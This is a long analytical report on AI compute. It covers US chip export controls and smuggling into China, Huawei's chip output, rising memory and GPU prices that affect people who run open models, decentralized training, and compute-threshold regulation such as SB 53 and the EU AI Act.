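The controls left Chinese buyers with slower chips for their money. Before the April 2025 halt, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with a combined speed of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 for the speed of one H100, when an H100 itself cost roughly $25,000. The comparison exaggerates the penalty because the H20 kept fast memory, which matters more than arithmetic speed for much of the work of running a model, though the penalty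 for training was real.

Renting abroad avoided this penalty, but the November rule should make it harder and more expensive. Providers have to spend time on licenses, and some will turn Chinese customers away. It is too early to measure any effect on rental prices. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm thinks Chinese labs may train at home and run their models in foreign data centers.

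Smugglers sell the chips that Chinese companies can't buy legally, at a premium. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company for $120 million, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a developer got a third of its compute this way and the rest at ordinary prices, its compute would cost 17% to 33% more overall. The smuggled chips would also have no warranty, and customs might seize a shipment.

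Huawei's Ascend chips are legal to buy in China, but they are slower and harder to program than Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, which has half the rated speed of the four-year-old H100. Nvidia's B300 costs about twice as much but does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips may have equal memory speed per dollar, so the Ascend's disadvantage is smaller for running models than for training them.

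Huawei's software, CANN, is the other difficulty. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

The shortage of HBM has also shaped Huawei's designs. The 950PR, which probably uses slower Chinese memory, has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 2025 chip. Huawei intends it for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Huawei saves its HBM for the version of the chip that writes answers, because that stage needs fast memory.

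### What outside estimates show

Epoch AI estimates that China had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It separately estimates the smuggled chips at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%.

The smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch AI guesses that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted compute but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, though both methods rely on some of the same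 cases.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs records often disagree for other reasons. SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggling totals more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, much more than the indictments allege.

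Even at the upper end of these estimates, China has a small fraction of the compute that American companies own. But the estimates don't isolate the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The estimates also leave out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's share of chip ownership has fallen since 2024 partly because American companies spent so much.

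Huawei has grown quickly from a low base. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million of its own to China, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. In speed, the 2026 chips add up to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. The estimate depends on where Huawei gets its memory:

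| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei can't legally replace. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The HBM rule appears to have hit its stated target after a delay.

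### What DeepSeek and Huawei say

When DeepSeek introduced its V4 models in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026). DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year.

The price did fall, but before those systems arrived in volume. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, setting the price at 3 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text) of new input and 6 yuan per million of output, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. In August, it raised these prices to 9 yuan and 27 yuan during busy hours, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%*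 (2026). The 1,100% increase in the headline applied only to input that DeepSeek had already stored from earlier requests.

The May discount implies original prices of 12 and 24 yuan, so DeepSeek's busy-hour rates in August were close to the original prices. DeepSeek (2026) halved the rates at other times and said this would make work easier to schedule. Charging more at busy hours is consistent with having enough chips at night but too few during the working day.

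The controls may not be the main reason for this. Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese cloud companies also raised prices for access to models, by as much as 463%. Yicai Global reported in May that HBM prices had risen more than sixfold in six months, and American companies faced the same memory shortage without any export controls. DeepSeek's statement in April is better evidence because the company specifically named high-end compute, but a company that sells a cheap model has reason to blame its suppliers for a high price.

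Huawei also said that its chips did part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei's announcement about V4 mainly concerned running the model. The South China Morning Post described the best Chinese models as still dependent on advanced American chips for training.

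### How far better algorithms help

Chinese developers have reduced the hardware their models need. In the usual design, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long documents take a great deal of computing and memory. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines two compressed forms of this comparison, which makes long inputs much more efficient to process. V4 also divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token, as earlier DeepSeek models did. Memory is the input China finds hardest to buy, so saving it matters more to DeepSeek than to a lab with plenty of high-bandwidth memory.

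In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by only about four months, although Chinese companies probably owned less than a tenth of the world's compute.

Published algorithms help a lab's rivals too. Suppose one lab has 100,000 chips, its rival has a million, and the first lab finds a way to halve the computing that a model needs. Its chips can now do the work of 200,000. Once the rival adopts the published method, its chips can do the work of 2 million, so it still has ten times as much computing power. Better algorithms let a lab with few chips reach a given level of ability sooner, but they don't close the gap unless the lab keeps them secret or the rival can't use them.

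They also do less for a lab that has many customers. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while the cost of running it grows with every user. DeepSeek could train a strong model and still lack the chips to serve everyone who wanted it, as it reported in April. The controls seem to have limited how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than they have limited the models' quality.

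### Whether the controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that by cutting China off from Nvidia, the United States has given Huawei a protected market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production, though it claims only a correlation. Geo News reports that the controls have increased Huawei's sales. The most lasting effect may be on software. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in CANN, Huawei's software for the chips, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips easier for others to use. Epoch AI thinks this process could narrow Nvidia's advantage but has only just begun.

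The argument assumes that China would have kept buying American chips without the export controls. BIS notes that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades, and in 2025 China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had agreed to allow its sale. So at least part of the shift to Huawei results from Chinese policy, and American sales might not have prevented it.

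The controls also make it harder for Huawei to offer a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and foreclosure is easier when rivals have no other supplier. Besides finished chips, BIS restricted the HBM and chipmaking machines that Huawei's suppliers need. The Chinese contract manufacturer SMIC can't get the most advanced lithography machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

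Chinese substitution is moving fastest in memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions for the whole Chinese memory industry, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but about 14 to 20 times what Huawei will make this year.

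The controls therefore probably do encourage Chinese suppliers, as critics argue, but those suppliers probably won't make up for the lost chips this decade. The case for the controls depends on whether a few years of advantage are worth facing a stronger competitor afterward.

### The security case and users of open models elsewhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies that trade by arguing that large models could help China's armed forces digest battlefield information, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for people without expertise to develop biological or chemical weapons. The November 2026 rule has a narrower purpose, which *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as stopping companies from using foreign data centers to evade the existing limits.

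The controls can slow China's whole AI industry more reliably than they can keep chips from a particular user. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers brought about as much compute into China as xAI, a leading American lab, had at the end of 2025. A military laboratory that needs a few thousand chips can probably get them. A company would need far more to train the world's best model and run it for hundreds of millions of people, and smuggling on that scale is much harder to hide.

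Slowing China's AI industry also affects people in other countries. Besides DeepSeek, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas all released strong open models in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If the controls make these companies train fewer or weaker models, a hospital in Kenya or a university in Chile that relies on open models loses too. Such users have lost little so far, because companies have continued to release strong open models.

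The chip shortage in China may have helped independent users. Hugging Face suggests that it led Chinese developers to many of the efficiency methods they have published, and a model that needs less memory is easier for a small organization to run. A developer that can't serve everyone also loses less by publishing its weights, since other companies can host the model on chips the developer couldn't have bought. The danger for independent users is that Chinese developers with investors to satisfy may keep their best models private.

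From a security perspective, though, a strong open model is part of the problem. People who want to misuse it can download it as easily as the hospital can, and the developer can't withdraw it later. On this view, fewer powerful Chinese open models would be a benefit of the controls. Whether reduced openness is a drawback depends on how dangerous the models are, and the same model may be harmless in the hands of most users but dangerous in the hands of a few.

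The US government has not used export controls to restrict open weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed that control.

The November rule requires a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which are not its target but which BIS considers likely routes to China. The rule exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian competitor can. The rule may reduce smuggling, but it also favors the hyperscalers that already own most of the world's AI compute.

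Nvidia will also require the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identity and location, according to Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't enforce its limits without such checks, since it would not know who was using the chips. The checks will apply to everyone who rents, including people who chose an independent cloud company to run an open model privately.

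## The cost of running open models outside the large clouds

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it takes enough memory to hold it. For a person at home, a university group or a small hosting company, that memory is often the largest expense. Its price rose almost sixfold in the year to August 2026, mainly because AI data centers are buying so much of the supply.

### How much memory a model needs

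A model's parameters are numbers, and a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits. There are eight bits in a byte, so the memory a model needs is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training. Most people who run models at home round the parameters to 4 bits, which cuts this to 500 gigabytes and usually reduces accuracy slightly. DeepSeek's V4 models have 1.6 trillion parameters (Pro) and 284 billion (Flash), so at 4 bits they take 800 and 142 gigabytes.

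The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. For each token, a model stores two lists of numbers in every layer so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a model with 60 layers and 1,024 two-byte numbers in each list, a token takes about a quarter of a megabyte, so a document of 100,000 tokens takes about 25 gigabytes. DeepSeek's compressed design needs much less, but its memory use still grows with the length of the text.

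This text memory is separate for each user, while everyone on a server can share one copy of the parameters. Someone who runs a trillion-parameter model alone on a 100,000-token document needs 525 gigabytes. A host with 100 such users needs 3,000 gigabytes, or 30 per user. This is the main reason sharing a large model is cheaper than running one privately.

Speed depends on memory too. To produce one token, the computer has to read every parameter that the token uses, so it can't write faster than

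tokens per second = memory speed / gigabytes read per token

An ordinary desktop computer reads about 90 gigabytes a second from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so the desktop can write at most 2.6 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. V4-Flash is four times larger but uses only 13 billion parameters, or 6.5 gigabytes, for each token. The same desktop could run it at up to 14 tokens a second if it had the 142 gigabytes of memory needed to hold the whole model. Models that use few of their parameters for each token suit home users, who can buy slow memory much more cheaply than fast memory.

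### What the memory costs

The average price of a 64-gigabyte kit of DDR5 memory rose from $191 in August 2025 to $1,118 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*, which used data from the parts-comparison site PCPartPicker. A widely repeated claim that the price rose from $190 to $700 has the starting price right. The $700 figure may have been accurate at some point in between, but it is far below the price in late 2026.

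At those averages, the price of a gigabyte rose from about $3 to about $17.50. The table applies these prices to models of different sizes, stored at 4 bits per parameter, and excludes the memory needed to hold text.

| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | Cost, August 2025 | Cost, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 3.5 GB | $10 | $61 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | $104 | $611 |
| 284 billion (DeepSeek V4-Flash) | 142 GB | $424 | $2,481 |
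| 1 trillion | 500 GB | $1,492 | $8,734 |
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 800 GB | $2,388 | $13,975 |

The last two rows understate the cost. Ordinary desktop computers hold at most 256 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model needs a server or a large workstation. Memory modules for these machines usually cost more per gigabyte.

In August, the cheapest 64-gigabyte memory kit that Tom's Hardware found cost $849, a third less than the average for its speed. The cheapest kits have become more expensive since then. BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026) lists a 64-gigabyte kit at $999.99 and puts the cheapest 32-gigabyte kit at about $485, up from $395 in September. The site earns commissions on the kits it recommends, so it has a reason to discourage waiting, but other prices from the time are similar. *DDR5 RAM prices are brutal right now* (Clark, 2026) recommends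 six 32-gigabyte kits for Black Friday, mainly because they cost less than $500. Tom's Hardware put the lowest price ever for such a kit at $72.

### Graphics cards and workstations

Graphics cards have much faster memory than desktop computers, but less of it. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second and holds 32 gigabytes. If a model fits on the card, it runs about 20 times as fast as it would from desktop memory.

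Entry-level Nvidia cards sold at or near their list prices in November 2025, when graphics cards were cheapest, according to a survey of ten countries by TechSpot (2026). The Nvidia RTX 5090 launched at $1,999. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, found it at $4,288 in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives a minimum of $5,000, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* mentions prices of $9,000. The $9,000 figure probably comes from the most expensive listings, but even the lowest price is more than double the launch price.

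Prices of cheaper cards have risen too. The 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti is one of the least expensive cards that can run a useful model, and by September it cost more than $700 in the United States, 70% above its list price (TechSpot, 2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose another 35% in the three months to late October. These figures use the lowest price at which a card was in stock, so most buyers paid more.

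At the August price, the 5090 costs $134 per gigabyte of memory, almost eight times the price of desktop memory. Five of these cards would hold V4-Flash with a little room left for text. They would have cost about $10,000 at launch and $21,000 in August, not including a computer that can power them.

Some small workstations avoid this problem because their processor and graphics chip share one large pool of fairly fast memory. In March 2025, Apple began selling a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes for $9,499, just enough memory for a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter, plus a short document. Apple dropped that option a year later. Nvidia began selling the DGX Spark, a desktop with 128 gigabytes, for $3,999 in October 2025 and raised the price to $4,699 in February 2026 because memory was scarce. The increase was small compared with that of memory sold separately, since the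 price also covers a processor and a case. Losing the large Mac Studio probably hurt independent users more, because nothing else in its price range could hold a model that big.

### Phones and laptops

Most people who run a model locally will use a device they bought for something else. Burch gives typical memory as 3 to 12 gigabytes for iPhones and 8 to 16 for laptops, and cites an estimate that 3 to 4 billion parameters may be the most a consumer device can handle. That estimate is too low for a laptop. Burch also writes that even the smallest language models need about 14 gigabytes, but that is the size of a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter, and the same model takes 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

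On these figures, the shortage has made large models much more expensive to run at home but hardly affects models small enough for a phone. A 4-billion-parameter model needs 2 gigabytes of memory, which cost about $35 at August's retail prices. This weakens Burch's suggestion that AI companies might want memory to be scarce so that people can't run models on their own devices.

Manufacturers respond to expensive memory by dropping their cheapest devices. In *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Gangwar (2026) reports the December forecasts of IDC, a market research firm. IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory used for storage. It expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025, and another 16.5% more in 2027, which would bring it to $682. It expects PCs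 to cost 15.7% more in 2027.

Shipments are falling most steeply for phones priced below $200. Manufacturers shipped 533 million of them in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC (2026). These phones were never going to run a strong model, but their owners are the people least able to pay for a subscription. Many will now keep an old phone or buy a secondhand one, so it will take longer before an ordinary phone can run a good model.

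IDC expects the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, because new memory factories will probably supply AI companies and servers first. Gangwar mentions industry sources who expect it to last until 2029 or 2030. TechInsights notes that current forecasts largely leave out robots and other devices with AI built in. If those sell well, their makers will also compete for memory with people who want to run models at home.

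### Renting the hardware

Renting avoids the cost of buying memory, but rental prices have risen too. Epoch AI estimates that they rose 30% between January and May 2026. SemiAnalysis tracked a similar increase in the price of one-year H100 contracts, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so V4-Pro needs at least ten, and in practice 16, because providers usually rent them in groups of eight. At $2.35 an hour each, 16 cost $37.60 an hour, or about $27,000 a month. In October 2025 they would have cost about $19,600 a month. A university department could afford this for a few days of experiments but probably not for a year. The lowest prices go to customers who commit for a year.

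Most independent users of a large open model pay a host by the token. The host rents or buys the hardware, loads the model and shares it among many customers. Suppose a host pays $40 an hour for servers that can produce 5,000 tokens a second. At full use, they produce 18 million tokens an hour at a cost of $2.22 per million. A 30% increase in rent would raise that to $2.89, while running the servers half full at the original rent would raise it to $4.44. Finding enough customers matters more to a small host than the rent does. This favors hosts that already have many customers.

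In August, DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro's output to 27 yuan (roughly $4) per million tokens at busy hours. This is only indirect evidence that independent hosts' prices have risen too, since anyone who hosts DeepSeek's models has to compete with its prices. Some hosts own their chips and could have kept their prices down. But those that rent chips have had to pay more, and a host that undercut DeepSeek in May could charge a good deal more in August and still be cheaper.

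The pressure will probably continue. In an informal analysis, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold, though they said the two rates are hard to compare directly. If they are roughly right, hosts without long-term chip contracts will have the most trouble getting more chips.

Renting 16 H100s for a month costs $27,000, which would buy almost 7 billion output tokens at $4 per million. A research group that needs 20 million tokens would pay about $80. Paying by the token is so much cheaper that only a heavy user or someone with strict privacy needs has a reason to rent whole servers. However, the host sees the user's text, chooses which models to offer and can withdraw them. The user can move to another host of the same model, which is impossible with a closed model sold only by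 its developer and a few approved clouds.

### What the four-month gap measures

Since January 2026, the best open model has trailed the best closed one by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results, a gap Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are about four months behind, slightly more than in October 2025. When models improve faster, the same lag in months leaves open models further behind in ability.

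The comparison is between the best model anyone can download and the best anyone can pay to use, and it does not account for the hardware the open model needs. It also understates how far behind open models are if a developer offers its best model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The lag is longer for someone with a single graphics card. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. Its example was an RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. The lag may not have changed since, but the card needed to stay within it now costs around twice as much.

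A person running open models on a good gaming computer was perhaps a year behind the best closed models, and a person using a hosting service was about four months behind. People who can't afford such a computer or who live where few hosting services operate may be further behind.

### What smaller models and compression can replace

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published in August 2025, show how capable small models can be. The larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller 21 billion, and OpenAI stored most of them at about 4 bits. By the formula above, the models need about 59 and 11 gigabytes of memory, so the smaller one fits on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. OpenAI reported that on its main reasoning tests the larger model came close to o4-mini, a closed model it had released four months earlier, and the smaller performed similarly to o3-mini.

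OpenAI also tested the same models on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about public figures. The larger model gave false answers to 49% of the questions and the smaller to 53%, compared with 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI said it had expected this because smaller models know less about the world. Users can partly compensate by giving the model documents or a search engine, but long documents take up memory, and a search engine makes the user dependent on an outside service again.

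Compression shrinks a large model instead of replacing it. Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4 makes the model four times smaller, and pruning, which sets unimportant parameters to zero, can shrink it further. Burch calculates that rounding to 4 bits and pruning half of the parameters would let a device hold a model eight times as large. This figure is too high because the computer also has to record which parameters are zero. One extra bit per parameter is enough for that, which brings the average to 4 × ½ + 1 = 3 bits per parameter and the factor to 16/3, or a little over five.

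Burch also cites SparseGPT, a pruning method that, combined with rounding, cut the memory of a 175-billion-parameter model by 75% with a 1% loss of accuracy. The compressed model would still need about 88 gigabytes, more than any gaming card has. Most independent users already run models at 4 bits, so going to 3 bits would cut their memory use by only another quarter. Burch's factor of eight is therefore a poor guide to how much further compression can help them.

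These savings are small compared with the price increase, except for people who were running models at 16 bits, for whom a fivefold compression almost cancels a sixfold price rise. People who were already using 4 bits have had to pay more.

### Training across many sites

Independent users could also try to train their own models by pooling scattered computers, but ordinary training methods make this almost impossible. Training takes many thousands of steps, and after each one, every computer has to exchange its corrections to the model with all the others. For a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, the corrections take up 144 gigabytes, and sending them once over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take more than three hours.

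In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method that reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then sends only the total change from its starting copy. The sites average these changes and start again from the updated model. In tests with eight sites, this worked as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. For the 72-billion-parameter model, sending the data would take an average of about 23 seconds per step instead of three hours. Later methods compress the changes much further.

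Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for this kind of training, used a different approach for INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. It started with QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Volunteers around the world could run the model to produce the attempts because this needs little communication between machines, while a central group of computers did the learning. But the project depended on a model that a large company had trained and published. For INTELLECT-3, later in 2025, Prime Intellect again started with a Chinese open model but trained it on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200s.

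In early 2026, a project called Templar trained Covenant-72B from scratch over the internet, using contributors who could join without anyone's approval. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored roughly as well as Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Covenant-72B therefore took about 5 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly seven times as many, and other labs had already used far more. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousandth the size of the leading labs' runs, but were growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the labs. At those rates the two would meet in about five years, but internet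 runs are unlikely to keep growing that fast, because twentyfold growth is much easier when starting with a few dozen servers.

Covenant-72B's contributors also needed expensive hardware. Each site in this type of training holds a complete copy of the model, and the usual method also stores two running averages for every parameter. At four bytes per number, the parameters and averages of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 864 gigabytes, so each site needs a server full of data-center GPUs. Training across many sites lets owners of such servers cooperate without a shared building or a single large investor, but it doesn't let a thousand people with gaming computers train a model like V4. The memory shortage makes this worse, since training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

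### Who can run open models, and who can train them

The shortage hasn't reduced the number of strong open models, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. New releases depend on a small group of companies, many of them Chinese and short of chips because of export controls. If these companies stopped publishing models, the four-month gap would grow by a month every month.

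Who can run an open model depends on its size. A 16-gigabyte card that costs $700 or more is enough for a model like the smaller gpt-oss, and almost anyone with internet access and a way to pay can use a much larger one through a host. The shortage has most hurt those who want to run a large model on their own hardware, such as a clinic with patient records it can't send to anyone else. The price of the memory alone for a trillion-parameter model rose from about $1,500 to almost $9,000 in a year. A hospital or a university can still afford that, but most individuals can't.

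Training a model is much more expensive than running one. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million at $2 an hour. At $2.35 an hour, the run would cost $6.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or failed runs. Adapting a published model costs far less. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington used a method called QLoRA to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU in a day, which would cost about $56 at $2.35 an hour. An independent group can therefore afford to change what an open model does, as long as a company has spent millions of dollars to train the model and has published it.

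## Hardware concentration, oversight and access for safety work

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, governments cannot reliably tell who is running it. The data centers that train the strongest models are much easier to find, so many plans for regulating AI start with compute. Concentrated ownership of compute makes those plans more practical, but it also lets a few companies decide what inspectors and outside researchers can see.

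### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the standard argument for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy data, a published algorithm or a trained model almost for free, but two people can't use the same chip at the same moment. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them.

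A government can use these properties to learn who is developing powerful AI, to steer hardware toward particular users, and to enforce rules. The tools that Sastry and colleagues describe range from reports by cloud companies to multiparty control, in which a cluster can't start a very large job until several parties, such as the developer and a regulator, have approved it. Some of these tools still need basic research.

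Five of the 19 authors on Sastry and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, but the paper openly acknowledges that compute controls can expose private data and concentrate power. The controls also miss dangerous specialized models that need little compute, and they do little about small deployments, because one copy of a model can run on fairly modest hardware. The paper therefore advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

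### Thresholds, customer checks and limits

A training threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a developer has legal duties. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, and a long training run might use 40% of that. In 90 days, one chip would then perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 3,200 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ about 32,000.

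The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for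 officials to check because companies know most about the risks. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress has not.

Customer checks have made less progress. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump took office a year later. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required checks on customers renting enough compute to train a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The main American rule now is the November 2026 license requirement for large rentals to Chinese companies. A customer that stayed within the rule's limit of about 760 H100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations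 and ten years to reach 10²⁶.

Limits on the runs themselves remain proposals.

| Tool | In force in late 2026 | Proposed or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Training thresholds | EU (10²⁵ operations), California (10²⁶) | A federal threshold of 10²⁵ |
| Cloud reporting and customer checks | US licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies | Commerce Department proposal of 2024, SB 1047 |
| Limits on large runs | None in the US or EU | Common limits for leading labs, caps on compute for improving models, multiparty control |

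Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, worked out which activities a cap on compute for improving models would have to count. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their research to avoid the cap, so their definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. It excludes some safety research and outside access to models so that a cap wouldn't discourage either.

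### What Kaplan's figure does to thresholds

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its loss figures.

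According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall below California's compute threshold. SB 53 still covers the company if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post noted that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, used more compute. But the law would not require Anthropic to publish anything about a record-setting model below the threshold, and a developer that never crossed the threshold would have no duties under the law.

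The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, but it could soon miss later models of equal ability. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched with 2.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 9 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the EU's threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more small developers.

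David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, already objects to a federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations on those grounds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer labs, and that it is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations behind leading models. Kaplan's figure weakens the second point, since many leading models are within a factor of ten of the threshold. The first point is stronger, because at $2.35 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $16 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. California's revenue condition is one way to spare such companies the heaviest duties.

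backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion. Some plans for an international agreement assume that governments could let better algorithms spread freely because they would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If 32,000 chips are enough for a leading model, that is a small fraction of what smugglers have probably brought into China.

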